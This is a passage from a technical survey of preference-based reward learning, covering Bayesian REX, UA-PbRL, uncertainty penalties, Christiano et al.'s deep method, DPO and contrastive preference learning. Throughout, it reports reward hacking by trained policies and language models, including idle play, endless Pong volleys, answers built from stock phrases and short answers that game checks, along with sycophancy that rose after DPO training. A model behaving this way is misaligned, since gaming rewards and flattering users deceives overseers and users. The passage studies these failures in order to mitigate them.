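In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break rows of bricks. The policy that PPO had trained on the MAP reward played very well, but its value at risk was worse than the idle policy's:

| Policy in Breakout | Predicted mean | 5th percentile | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy D | 13.9 | 6.2 | 41.2 |
| MAP policy | 98.2 | −370.2 | 401.0 |
| Idle policy | 41.2 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
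| MAP policy, after two more rankings | 606.8 | 289.1 | 401.0 |
| Idle policy, after two more rankings | −5.0 | −13.5 | 0.0 |

The best recording had scored only 32. As Brown and colleagues explain, the rankings could not rule out a reward for breaking only the lower rows, and the MAP policy broke the upper ones too. Rejecting every policy with a low 5th percentile would have eliminated the idle policy in Beam Rider, but also the best policy in Breakout. A low 5th percentile under the posterior can indicate reward hacking, but it can also result from good behaviour that is new.

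To correct this, Brown and colleagues ranked one play by the MAP policy above the 12 original recordings and one by the idle policy below them, then sampled the posterior again. The new posterior separated the two policies correctly (last two rows). A low 5th percentile is therefore a good reason to show the behaviour to a person before rejecting it. This was a favourable test, though, because the new rankings covered exactly the two policies being compared.

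The posterior can also miss a hack altogether. The idle policy scores zero in all five games, but the predictions for it varied widely:

| Game | Idle policy: mean | Idle policy: 5th percentile | Policy D: mean | Policy D: 5th percentile | Steps, idle and D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 102.5 | −1,557.1 | 57.6 | 31.5 | 99,994 and 2,965 |
| Breakout | 41.2 | 1.0 | 13.9 | 6.2 | 7,000 and 1,021 |
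| Enduro | 245.9 | −31.7 | 526.2 | 192.9 | 3,322 and 3,888 |
| Seaquest | 2,471.6 | 842.5 | 55.8 | 25.3 | 99,994 and 2,265 |
| Space Invaders | 18.8 | 3.8 | 150.5 | 63.8 | 504 and 848 |

In Enduro and Space Invaders, idleness does not prolong the game, and the mean alone is enough to identify it as a poor policy. In Seaquest, however, doing nothing scored very highly under nearly all the posterior samples. Adding one more ranked recording, of 3,000 idle steps, lowered the 5th percentile to −578.2, but this fix depended on someone thinking to include such a recording.

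Training a policy on the learned reward makes this harder to detect. On 2,000-step stretches of Beam Rider, the MAP policy, trained with PPO on that reward, scored 649.4, while a policy trained on the real score got 2,135.2. The posterior overrated the MAP policy even at its pessimistic 5th percentile, which was 38.1, above the other policy's mean of 36.7.

Another measure of uncertainty would not necessarily have helped. When Brown and colleagues repeated the test with an ensemble of five networks, the idle policy had the lowest predicted mean in every game. But in Breakout and Seaquest, the ensemble also rated the weakest of the four partly trained policies above the other three. It seems to have penalised long games, which would make its low rating of the idle policy partly accidental.

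### Optimising for the bad cases

Value at risk does not measure how bad the worst cases are. Suppose a policy returns 10 under 96 of 100 posterior samples and −1,000 under the other four. The 5 per cent value at risk is the fifth-lowest return, which is 10, so the policy looks acceptable by this measure. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average of the lowest 5 per cent of returns, which is −798.

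Brown and colleagues used value at risk only to judge finished policies. Training a policy to maximise either measure is harder than using the mean, because the learner cannot simply average the samples into one reward function beforehand. For $M$ posterior samples with returns $R_m(\pi)$,

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(\pi) = \min_{q} \sum_{m=1}^{M} q_m R_m(\pi), \qquad 0 \le q_m \le \frac{1}{\alpha M}, \quad \sum_{m} q_m = 1.$$

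The weights $q$ fall on whichever samples are worst for the current policy, so they change as the policy improves.

### UA-PbRL

In *A Distributional Approach to Uncertainty-Aware Preference Alignment Using Offline Demonstrations*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) train a policy to optimise CVaR using only recorded trajectories and comparisons between them. Their method, UA-PbRL (Uncertainty-Aware Preference-based Reinforcement Learning), is designed for data in which some trajectories appear in many comparisons and others in very few.

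It begins with a MAP estimate of each trajectory's return. Let $u_i = \exp(R(\tau_i))$ be the strength of trajectory $i$, with the average trajectory at strength 1, and let $n_{ij}$ be the number of times it beat trajectory $j$. The method repeats the update

$$u_i \leftarrow \frac{\alpha_i/(u_i + 1) + \sum_j n_{ij}\, u_j/(u_i + u_j)}{\beta_i/(u_i + 1) + \sum_j n_{ji}/(u_i + u_j)}.$$

$\alpha_i$ and $\beta_i$ come from a Beta prior on the probability that trajectory $i$ beats the average one, and act as extra wins and losses against that average opponent. With $\alpha_i = \beta_i = 1$, a trajectory that has won its only comparison, against an average opponent, has strength 2 and a two-in-three chance of beating such an opponent again. After ten wins in ten such comparisons, its strength is 11 and the chance is 0.92.

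Xu and colleagues, however, train a network to predict the prior's $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_i$ instead of leaving them at one win and one loss. They train it on the same comparisons that later enter the update. In the simple counting version of their method, the single win raises $\alpha_i$ to 2 and then counts again in the update, so the strength becomes 3 instead of 2.

A second network outputs a mean and a standard deviation for the reward of each step. In training, the method draws a return from this network, applies a fixed number of MAP updates to it, and adjusts the network to shrink the squared gap between the drawn and updated returns. This is a questionable way to measure uncertainty. Xu and colleagues prove that the updates reach the same maximum from any starting point, so with enough updates every draw would end at the same value. The gap would then be smallest with a standard deviation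 of zero, even for a trajectory that has been compared only once. Xu and colleagues argue that stopping early leaves a spread that still reflects the posterior variance, but the updated draws are not samples from the posterior.

To produce a policy, the method learns the distribution of returns after each action, using a conservative penalty like the one above. It then picks actions to maximise the average of the worst 10 per cent of those returns.

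The main tests include robots that can reach a goal through a region with random disturbances or by a longer, safer route. In the simulated Ant task, a four-legged robot produced these results over 100 episodes and four training runs:

| Method | Mean return | Mean of worst 10% | Steps in risky region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary preference-based learning | −1,814.6 | −3,092.0 | 58.4 |
| UA-PbRL with a uniform prior | −2,060.5 | −2,577.2 | 44.4 |
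| UA-PbRL maximising the mean | −1,768.3 | −2,635.1 | 53.2 |
| UA-PbRL | −1,896.2 | −2,215.3 | 21.8 |

The full method had a slightly lower average return but did much better in its worst episodes, and both the learned prior and the CVaR objective contributed. A more cautious objective, which targeted the worst 5 per cent of returns, reduced the steps in the risky region only to 19.1 and lowered the return in the worst tenth of episodes to −2,419.9. In three maze tasks, UA-PbRL cut the average steps in the risky region from 273 to 86, from 121 to 5 and from 71 to 28. The first maze result is unreliable because the standard deviation across runs was also 86.

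Xu and colleagues also used public human comparisons for two simulated walking robots and added occasional penalties for speeding or leaning too far. UA-PbRL had the highest mean return on three of four data sets and nearly matched the best on the fourth. On one data set, it scored 678.9, compared with 448.7 for ordinary preference learning.

In all these tasks, risky behaviour was rare or varied in the recordings, so avoiding unfamiliar behaviour also meant avoiding danger. The results do not show how the method would treat a rare but safe route, the case that caused trouble in Breakout.

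In a language-model test on 280 prompts, GPT-4o rated the answers of a model trained with UA-PbRL above those of the original model 65.7 per cent of the time, compared with 59.3 per cent for a model trained the ordinary way. With so few prompts, the gap of about six points could be due to chance.

### Penalties for language models

Language models trained on a learned reward can earn high scores for poor answers. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024) shows a model that answered a question about charitable companies by repeating phrases such as "ensure integrity and quality". Its reward model scored the answer 7.1, while a larger model that stood in for human judgement scored it −0.9. Researchers call it over-optimisation when the learned reward keeps rising while the true quality falls.

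Yang and colleagues trained a reward model with 70 million parameters on preferences from that larger judge. They then applied a Laplace approximation to the small set of weights that they had fine-tuned. This gives each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a MAP reward and a variance $\Lambda(x,y)$, and they score answers by

$$r_{\text{MAP}}(x,y) - k\,\Lambda(x,y) \quad \text{or} \quad r_{\text{MAP}}(x,y) - k\sqrt{\Lambda(x,y)}.$$

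They tested the scores by best-of-$n$ sampling, in which a language model writes $n$ answers and the reward model picks one. They sampled 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. With the MAP reward alone, the judge's score rose and then fell as $n$ grew. Both penalties improved this score considerably. Averaging an ensemble of reward models also beat the single MAP model, and penalising the ensemble's uncertainty improved the results again. The paper's conclusion extends the claim to reinforcement learning, but its results section covers only best-of-$n$.

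The size of the penalty, $k$, is usually a matter of trial and error. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a value for it. Reinforcement learning for language models normally includes a second penalty, with coefficient $\beta$, for drifting away from the original model. (This is a different $\beta$ from the one in the response model.) They imagine an adversary who can shift the reward distribution towards low values but pays for each shift at the same rate $\beta$. The resulting score is

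$$\tilde r = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-r/\beta}\right],$$

which equals $\mu - \sigma^2/(2\beta)$ if the reward is Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. A very large $\beta$ gives the mean, and a very small one gives the worst case.

The Gaussian formula can score an answer far too low. Suppose that eight of ten reward models give an answer a reward of 1 and the other two give it −1. With $\beta = 1$, the exact score is 0.18 and the Gaussian formula gives 0.24. With $\beta = 0.1$, the exact score is −0.84, but the formula gives −2.96, well below the reward from any of the ten models.

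Hahami and colleagues also derive the opposite rule, $\mu + \sigma^2/(2\beta)$, from a Bayesian treatment without an adversary, and the expected-return argument in the previous section leads to $\mu$ alone. Bayes' rule therefore does not require a penalty for uncertainty. The reason to add one is that the posterior may itself be wrong in unfamiliar places. Their paper has no experiments showing which value of $k$ works best.

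Later empirical work mostly agrees with Yang and colleagues. Hong and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Lou and colleagues in which reward models with explicit uncertainty improved both best-of-$n$ selection and policy training. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* reports substantially less over-optimisation from a model with sparse, non-negative features, which are meant to suppress biases such as a preference for long answers. That method changes the reward model itself, so its success is not direct evidence for a penalty.

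*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) gives conditions under which an uncertainty penalty should work in best-of-$n$ sampling. The uncertainty has to be small for typical answers and large for atypical ones, and the penalised score should stay below the true reward but close to it for good answers. If the score were not close to the true reward for good answers, the penalty would rule out an unusually good answer along with gibberish.

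The first condition fails when several models make the same mistake. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (Qiao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studies reward models that estimate the chance that a partial solution will lead to a correct answer. These models learn from correctness labels, not human preferences. They tend to overestimate that chance when a strong language model generated the training data and a weaker one has to finish the solution.

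Qiao and colleagues weight each member of an ensemble by its estimated reliability, then multiply the weight by $\exp(-r_m/\beta_2)$, where $r_m$ is that member's prediction and $\beta_2$ controls how cautious the estimate is. They report more accurate rewards and better selection of answers. If two equally reliable members predict 0.9 and 0.5, setting $\beta_2 = 0.2$ lowers the estimate from 0.70 to 0.55. The estimate stays at 0.9 when both predict 0.9, regardless of the true reward.

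## Comparison with deep reinforcement learning from preferences

By 2017, Bayesian methods could learn from comparisons on small control problems and in driving simulators, but only after an engineer had written down suitable features. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) avoided the need for these features by using people's comparisons to train neural networks that predict reward. They used reinforcement learning to train a policy on the predicted rewards.

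### Three processes at once

The policy and the reward model $\hat r(s,a)$ develop together. Three processes run asynchronously, meaning that none waits for the others:

1. The policy acts in the environment, and reinforcement learning adjusts it to collect more predicted reward.
2. The program cuts clips from the resulting trajectories and sends pairs of them to a person.
3. Supervised learning fits the reward model to the answers.

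The policy is therefore trained on a reward that keeps changing. Christiano and colleagues chose policy gradient algorithms, which adjust the action probabilities directly, because they work well when the reward changes. The algorithm requests comparisons less often as training proceeds. In the robotics tasks, a quarter of the comparisons showed the behaviour of an untrained policy, and the rate of requests fell by half over the first two million steps.

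Clips last one to two seconds. The person picks the better of two clips, declares a tie, or says they can't tell, in which case the program discards the pair. The two clips usually start from different states, because the algorithm cannot reset the environment to a chosen state. Wirth and colleagues had warned that people might then prefer a clip for its starting state rather than for the behaviour it shows. People comparing clips of Atari games had written instructions to ignore how the player had got into its situation and judge only what happened in the clip.

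### Fitting the reward model

The response model is Bradley-Terry with $\beta = 1$, applied to the undiscounted sum of predicted rewards in each clip. It gives the probability $\hat P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2)$ that the person prefers the first clip.

Let $\mu = 1$ if the person preferred the first clip, 0 if they preferred the second, and ½ for a tie. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss,

$$-\sum \left[\mu \log \hat P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) + (1 - \mu) \log \hat P(\tau_2 \succ \tau_1)\right].$$

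For a clear preference, this loss is the negative log-likelihood of the answer, so training the network maximizes the same likelihood that Bayesian reward learners use.

Among other changes, Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time, which replaces $\hat P$ with $0.9 \hat P + 0.05$. If two clips differ by 10 units of return, the probability that a person chooses the worse one is about 1 in 22,000 under the plain model and about 1 in 20 under the adjusted model, so a single mistake on an obvious pair distorts the fitted reward much less.

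Christiano and colleagues also trained an ensemble of three networks, each on a bootstrap sample of the answers, drawn at random with replacement until it was as large as the original data. Such a sample leaves out about 37 per cent of the answers ($1/e$), the same fraction that they held back to check each network for overfitting. The reward for the policy is the average of the three networks' predictions. They normalised each network's output before averaging, because comparisons leave the level and scale of the reward undetermined, and a network with large outputs would otherwise dominate.

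To choose queries, the program samples about ten times as many pairs as it will show. It keeps those on which the networks' predictions have the highest variance. If each network $m$ predicts a probability $p_m$ that the person will prefer the first clip, and $\bar p$ is the average prediction, then

$$\text{Var}(p_m) = \bar p(1 - \bar p) - \text{average of } p_m(1 - p_m).$$

Information gain has the same structure, with entropy in place of variance. The criterion is sensible in principle, but three networks estimate it poorly. With three independent draws from a normal distribution, the estimated variance is less than a tenth of the true variance about 10 per cent of the time.

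### Robots, Atari games and a backflip

The first experiments used standard tasks but hid the true reward from the learner. The researchers also removed indirect clues to the reward by blanking out the score on the Atari screens and continuing episodes after a robot fell over, since an early ending would reveal that falling is bad.

In eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 human answers produced policies nearly as good as those trained on the true reward. With 1,400 error-free answers from a program, the policies did slightly better than those trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward gave credit for behaviour that usually leads to success, which makes learning easier. Human answers were generally 50–100% as useful as the program's. They worked better than the program's for a four-legged robot called Ant, apparently because the instructions asked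 people to prefer an upright robot.

Results were mixed in seven Atari games, with 5,500 human answers per game. Policies trained on human answers usually did about as well as those trained on the same number of program answers, or slightly worse, and often about as well as those trained on 40 per cent fewer program answers. In Space Invaders and Breakout, even policies trained on the program's answers never matched those trained on the true score. In Qbert, the policy trained on human answers failed to finish the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, the policy trained on human answers did better than the one trained on the true score with the same learning algorithm. A policy that explores at random seldom passes another car, so it seldom scores, but people also rewarded progress towards passing one.

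Each result from human feedback comes from a single training run, while the other curves average three or five runs. One of the researchers supplied the answers for two of the robotics tasks. Contractors judged the rest using written criteria, such as preferring the robot that moved further right and using height to settle near ties. The experiments therefore show that a network can recover a known goal from human answers, but they are weaker evidence about goals that nobody has stated.

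The researchers also taught three behaviours that had no reward function, answering the queries themselves. A one-legged robot learned to perform repeated backflips from 900 queries in less than an hour. Another robot learned to run on one leg from 800 queries, and a car in Enduro learned to stay level with other cars from about 1,300. The researchers judged these behaviours by watching them.

In an Atari game, people saw 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips, which contain 275,000 steps, or about 0.55 per cent of the 50 million steps the policy took. Christiano and colleagues estimated that a training run cost about $25 in computing, while 5,000 answers would cost about $36 in labour at the US minimum wage. They concluded that reducing the number of answers further would bring diminishing returns. That conclusion is reasonable when contractors answer thousands of questions, but not when a robot has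 to learn one passenger's preferences.

### Removing parts of the algorithm

The researchers then removed parts of the method one at a time, with a program answering the queries. In some tasks, choosing queries at random worked better than choosing them by the ensemble's variance, so the ensemble's disagreement was an unreliable guide to which queries were useful.

Collecting all the comparisons at the start of training did much more harm. In Pong, the resulting policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, so it played extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of shots. The reward model had captured only part of the true reward, and the policy exploited the omission. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people need to keep providing comparisons while the policy trains. Brown and colleagues' later experiment in Breakout, where two new rankings corrected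 the posterior, supports this conclusion.

Comparing single frames instead of clips also made learning much less efficient. Longer clips gave more information per comparison but less per frame. With very short clips, people needed time just to understand what was happening. The researchers therefore chose the shortest length at which judging time grew in proportion to clip length.

In a final test, the network learned from the exact total reward of each clip instead of from comparisons. Comparisons worked much better in the robotics tasks, probably because the rewards varied so widely in size that the totals were hard to predict. In Atari, neither kind of data was consistently better.

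### Side by side with the target-policy method

Christiano and colleagues took the form of their queries from Wilson and colleagues, but almost everything after the answer is different.

| | Target-policy method (2012) | Deep reward model (2017) |
|---|---|---|
| What the learner infers | A target policy | A reward for each state and action |
| Model | Softmax policy with hand-written features | Neural networks that learn their own features |
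| Inference | Posterior samples from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | Gradient descent on a cross-entropy loss, with an L2 penalty |
| Uncertainty | Spread of the posterior samples | Disagreement among three networks |
| How it produces behaviour | Runs the best sample, an approximate MAP policy | Trains a policy on the average predicted reward |
| Simulator and resets | Must simulate from the starting state of every query | Needs an environment to practise in, but no resets to chosen states |
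| Number of answers | About 25 random queries in acrobot, over 500 in mountain car | 700 per robotics task, 5,500 per Atari game |
| Source of answers | A program that follows the response model | Mostly contractors, with programs for comparison |
| Largest tasks | Balancing a bicycle, with 100 policy parameters | Robots with dozens of degrees of freedom, and Atari games played from the screen |

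The papers do not test the two methods on the same tasks under the same conditions, so the number of preference answers each method used does not show which learns faster.

Christiano and colleagues wrote that it was "not clear" whether the 2012 method could extend to complex tasks or work with real human answers. Later studies showed that Bayesian methods can work with real human answers when they infer a reward function from a few features. It is still partly unclear whether Bayesian methods extend to complex tasks. Bayesian REX handled Atari games and PreferenceEKF handled simulated walking robots, but both restricted the posterior to a small part of the network's possible weights, and most of the answers they used were synthetic. None of these studies tested a posterior over target policies.

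### Bayesian elements in the deep method

Training a reward model with an L2 penalty amounts to searching for a MAP estimate of its weights, as derived earlier. But in the 2017 algorithm, the researchers adjusted the penalty during training to keep the loss on held-out answers between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. A network that overfitted got a stronger penalty, which corresponds to a narrower prior. This is a sensible way to prevent overfitting, but the resulting prior is not based on any belief about what the person wants.

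The bootstrapped ensemble roughly approximates a posterior. Suppose a person sees the same pair of clips ten times and prefers the first clip seven times. Across many bootstrapped data sets, the proportion of answers for the first clip has a standard deviation of 0.145. With a uniform prior on the probability that the person prefers the first clip, the posterior standard deviation is similar, at 0.131. If the person prefers the first clip all ten times, however, every bootstrapped data set is identical and the spread is zero. The posterior standard deviation is still 0.077, because someone who gives the same answer ten times might still answer differently the next time. Networks with different random starting weights may still disagree, but how much they disagree then depends on the training procedure as well as the evidence.

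In one respect, the deep method makes more use of its uncertainty. Wilson and colleagues ran only their best posterior sample, whereas Christiano and colleagues trained their policy on an average of three reward models, which is more like using the posterior mean. The average is crude, though, because normalisation gives a model that assigns nearly equal rewards to all behaviour as much influence as one that assigns very different rewards.

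### Direct preference optimisation

Running reinforcement learning on a learned reward is complicated and often unstable. In 2023, two methods avoided this step by fitting a policy directly to the comparisons, as Wilson and colleagues had done.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began with the usual objective for language models. Given a prompt $x$, the model should write answers $y$ that earn a high reward without drifting too far from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the model as it was before preference training:

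$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Here $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for drifting, not the reliability of the person. For any reward function, the best policy is

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Computing $Z(x)$ would require a sum over every possible answer. But solving the equation for the reward gives

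$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

Both answers in a comparison respond to the same prompt, so they have the same $Z(x)$, and it disappears when the Bradley-Terry model subtracts one reward from the other. The result is a likelihood that contains only the two language models:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-[h(y_1) - h(y_2)]\right)}, \qquad h(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

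Direct preference optimisation (DPO) adjusts the weights of $\pi$ to maximise this likelihood. Each step makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one, and the step is larger when the current model ranks the pair wrongly.

Suppose the reference model considers two answers equally likely and the person prefers the first. The trained model gives this preference a probability of 0.73 when $h(y_1)$ exceeds $h(y_2)$ by 1. This requires the first answer to become 2.7 times as likely as the second if $\beta = 1$, and about 22,000 times as likely if $\beta = 0.1$. A small $\beta$ therefore allows the model to move much further from the reference.

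The formula for $\pi_r$ looks like Bayes' rule with the reference model as the prior, but it defines a distribution over answers to a prompt, not over hypotheses about what people want. DPO finds a maximum likelihood estimate and gives no measure of uncertainty about the reward. As with a linear reward and no prior, that estimate may not exist. If a pair appears once in the data, the likelihood keeps rising as the probability of the rejected answer falls towards zero, whatever the value of $\beta$. Developers limit this by training briefly. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes a single pass over more than 100,000 pairs with a learning rate of $10^{-6}$.

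Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models with up to 6 billion parameters. For posts from the online forum Reddit, GPT-4 rated DPO's summaries better than human-written ones about 61 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent for PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm. Human judges preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58 per cent of the time. For news articles, which were not in either method's training data, DPO's summaries beat the human-written ones 36 per cent of the time, while PPO's beat them 26 per cent of the time.

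The evidence from dialogue was less direct. The researchers could not get a public PPO model to do better than its untrained base model, so as a stand-in for PPO they used the answer that a reward model scored highest out of 128. DPO did about as well. These results established DPO as a much simpler alternative, but did not show that it would outperform well-tuned reinforcement learning on larger models.

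### Contrastive preference learning

DPO treats a whole answer as a single action. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov et al., 2023) fits policies to comparisons of longer sequences and also changes the response model. Suppose a car earns a reward only when it reaches its motorway exit. In one clip it moves towards the exit lane, in another it moves away, and both clips end before the exit. The clips have equal returns, so a response model based on returns predicts that each is equally likely to be preferred, although a passenger who wanted to leave the motorway would prefer the first.

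Hejna and colleagues assume that people judge regret instead, meaning how much expected return each action gives up compared with acting optimally. Because their objective includes a bonus for randomness, with weight $\alpha$, the negative regret of an action equals $\alpha$ times the logarithm of its probability under the optimal policy. A clip's score is therefore

$$\sum_t \gamma^t \alpha \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t),$$

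and the probability of preferring a clip is a logistic function of the difference in scores. Fitting $\pi$ to the answers takes only supervised learning. DPO is a special case in which each clip contains one action and both begin in the same state.

With limited data, many policies fit the comparisons equally well, including some that favour unrecorded actions. The method therefore multiplies the rejected clip's score by a number below 1, a correction adapted from An and colleagues. This favours policies that give the recorded actions a high probability.

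On six simulated robot-arm tasks, Hejna and colleagues compared contrastive preference learning with a method that learned a reward and then trained a policy offline. When the policies saw the robot's state and each clip appeared in only one comparison, contrastive preference learning did better on five of the tasks. With camera images and the same kind of data, the two methods did about equally well. In a test with images, contrastive preference learning trained 2.1 million parameters and took 10.2 hours, compared with 9.6 million parameters and 16.5 hours for the other method. The answers were synthetic and followed the regret model, which favoured contrastive preference learning in the same way that Wilson and colleagues' experiments favoured their method.

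The results with human answers were less consistent. Contrastive preference learning scored higher than the reward-based method on one set of recordings of a hopping robot (109.1 against 88.6) but lower on one set from a walking robot (48.3 against 71.6). Hejna and colleagues suspect that the person who judged the walking robot followed a fixed rule that did not match the regret model. They had also used the 100 or 500 human answers in each data set to train a preference predictor, which then labelled many more pairs.

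### Three likelihoods for a policy

The three methods that fit a policy directly make different assumptions about what a comparison means.

| Method | Score of a clip or answer | Response curve | Result of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target policy (2012) | Minus the expected distance from the policy's own trajectories | Normal | Samples from a posterior |
| DPO | $\beta \log \left[\pi(y \mid x) / \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\right]$ | Logistic | One policy |
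| Contrastive preference learning | $\sum_t \gamma^t \alpha \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$ | Logistic | One policy |

In the earlier one-step example, the target policy picks action 0 with probability 0.6. Under the 2012 model with $\sigma_r = 1$, a person prefers a clip of action 0 with probability 0.579. Under contrastive preference learning with $\alpha = 1$, the probability is exactly 0.6. If the target always picks action 0, the 2012 model gives 0.841 and contrastive preference learning gives 1. The 2012 model keeps the person's errors separate from the target's randomness, whereas in contrastive preference learning a deterministic policy implies that the person never makes a mistake.

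The methods also treat recovery from a mistake differently. Suppose a car drifts into the next lane in the first step of a ten-step clip, then drives sensibly there. The 2012 model compares the clip with what the target policy would have done from the start, so the car is in the wrong place for the rest of the clip and the distance between the two trajectories keeps growing. Contrastive preference learning evaluates each action in the state the car has reached, so only the first action counts against the clip. This also means it needs no simulator to work out where the policy would have gone.

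### Preference training in 2025 and 2026

Learning from preferences is now one of several stages in training language models. In the typical sequence that *WildTrace* (2026) describes, developers first train a model on example answers, then use DPO, and also apply reinforcement learning. The reward for reinforcement learning often comes from a program that checks whether a mathematical answer is correct or whether code works. *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (2026) describes a growing shift from preferences to such verifiable rewards. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), developers often skip preference training for reasoning models and agents. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) uses verifiable rewards because a program could check every task in its training set, and because errors in a learned reward model might have dominated the training signal.

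Both the two-stage approach of 2017 and the direct approach remain common among developers who use preferences. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a reward model initialised from a 72-billion-parameter language model and trained on human comparisons with the Bradley-Terry loss. One pass over the data worked better than longer training. Other teams use generative reward models, which write out a judgement instead of only producing a score. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) cites evidence that these generalise better and reduce reward hacking. The advantage may depend on size. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), score-only models did better at 7 to 8 billion parameters, but generative models improved more as they grew.

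*Rufus-Air* (2026) uses reinforcement learning instead of DPO so that the reward applies to the model's own current answers rather than a fixed set of pairs. It uses an existing reward model, so no person judged the new answers. Scoring current answers this way addresses only part of the problem that Christiano and colleagues found in Pong, where the reward model needed fresh human comparisons as the policy changed. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes production systems that repeatedly update both the preference data and the reward models.

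The preference labels used in DPO often don't come from people. For *Olmo 3* (2025), an openly documented language model, the developers paired answers from a strong model with answers from a much weaker one and labelled the strong model's answer as preferred. They argue that the gap in quality matters more than the quality of either answer. But a model trained on these pairs also learns any other differences between the strong and weak models. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the rate of sycophantic agreement (agreeing with users to please them) in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model more than doubled after the DPO stage. Training only on pairs judged by another language model led to a lower rate than training only on the strong-versus-weak pairs.

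DPO can also fail in more ordinary ways. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) reports that DPO lowered accuracy until the developers switched off two mechanisms that balance work between parts of the network. In *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026), a company used DPO to try to make its model follow instructions better, but it brought no improvement and made answers about 1.5 times as long. The company then tried verifiable rewards, which replace a learned reward with a program, but the model still learned to hack the reward by giving short, useless answers that satisfied the checks. One answer contained only some required initials.

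AI developers still use human comparisons. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in June 2026 that crowd workers help improve its models through "preference selection". Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists human-preference data among the model's training data.

Robotics researchers still use explicit Bayesian inference. Tung and colleagues propose following it with reinforcement learning or trajectory optimisation to produce the behaviour. Each participant gave six answers per method and task, which is far too few to train a neural reward model from scratch but enough to learn something about a few reward weights.

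## When people do not answer as the model assumes

A Bayesian learner can learn something from six answers because the response model determines what each answer means. The calculations so far have mostly assumed that one of the learner's hypotheses describes the person. When none does, statisticians call the model misspecified, and more answers narrow the posterior around a wrong hypothesis.

### A passenger who cares about something else

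Suppose the learner's only feature is speed, while the passenger cares only about gentle braking, with a weight of 1. In every pair of merges, the first is one unit faster. In 80 per cent of the pairs the faster merge also brakes more gently, by two units, and in the other 20 per cent it brakes more harshly by the same amount. The passenger picks the gentler merge with probability 0.881, so they pick the faster one in about 73 per cent of all pairs ($0.8 \times 0.881 + 0.2 \times 0.119$).

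A Bradley-Terry model whose only feature is speed can reproduce this figure with a weight of 0.99, even though the true weight on speed is zero. With a wide prior, 100 typical answers give a posterior centred near 0.99 with a standard deviation of about 0.22. After 10,000 answers, the standard deviation is 0.02.

The log-likelihood is a sum over answers, so a hypothesis's small average advantage accumulates. Here the weight 0.99 gains 0.108 per answer over the weight zero, so after 100 answers it is about 50,000 times as likely. In general, the posterior concentrates on whichever available hypothesis best predicts answers to the kind of queries the learner asked.

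The estimate predicts reasonably well when new pairs resemble the old ones. But on a road where fast merges always require harsh braking, the model gives the faster merge a probability of 0.73, while the passenger picks it 12 per cent of the time. This error cannot be detected from the width of the posterior, which is narrow. An active learner might even stop querying the passenger, because after 100 answers the expected information gain from another such query is only about 0.007 bits.

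Repeating some questions can reveal the problem. The fitted model predicts that the passenger will answer a repeated pair the same way 60 per cent of the time. The real passenger does so 79 per cent of the time, because part of the apparent noise is a consistent preference about braking. The test is less useful if people remember their first answer and stick to it.

### What studies with people have measured

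Wilson and colleagues' synthetic expert could not expose failures that arise when people do not answer as the model assumes. Sadigh and colleagues tested their driving method on people and learned similar reward functions across participants. Bıyık and colleagues' studies with a Fetch, a mobile robot with one arm, relied mainly on participants' ratings of the robot's behaviour and questions.

*Learning from Richer Human Guidance* added a follow-up question about which feature mattered most in the person's choice. In a laboratory driving study, most participants preferred the trajectories learned with these extra questions. Basu (2019), in *Personalizing Autonomous Driving with Rich Human Guidance*, reports that most also found the car more intelligent, effective and trustworthy when it asked them.

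People evidently like much of the behaviour that these methods produce, but their ratings are weak evidence of whether the posterior's confidence is justified. To find out, researchers would have to test calibration on real people's answers, as the PreferenceEKF study did on a program's answers. The mini-golf study came closer by testing each model's predictions on people's held-out answers.

### Mistakes on easy questions

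Under the Bradley-Terry model, mistakes become very rare as the difference in reward between two clips grows. But people also press the wrong button, lose concentration or misunderstand the task, even when the difference is large. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) asked people to compare routes for a delivery van in a simple computer game. They discarded the data of anyone who preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one. That is sensible in an experiment, but a car that learns only from its passenger cannot discard that passenger's data.

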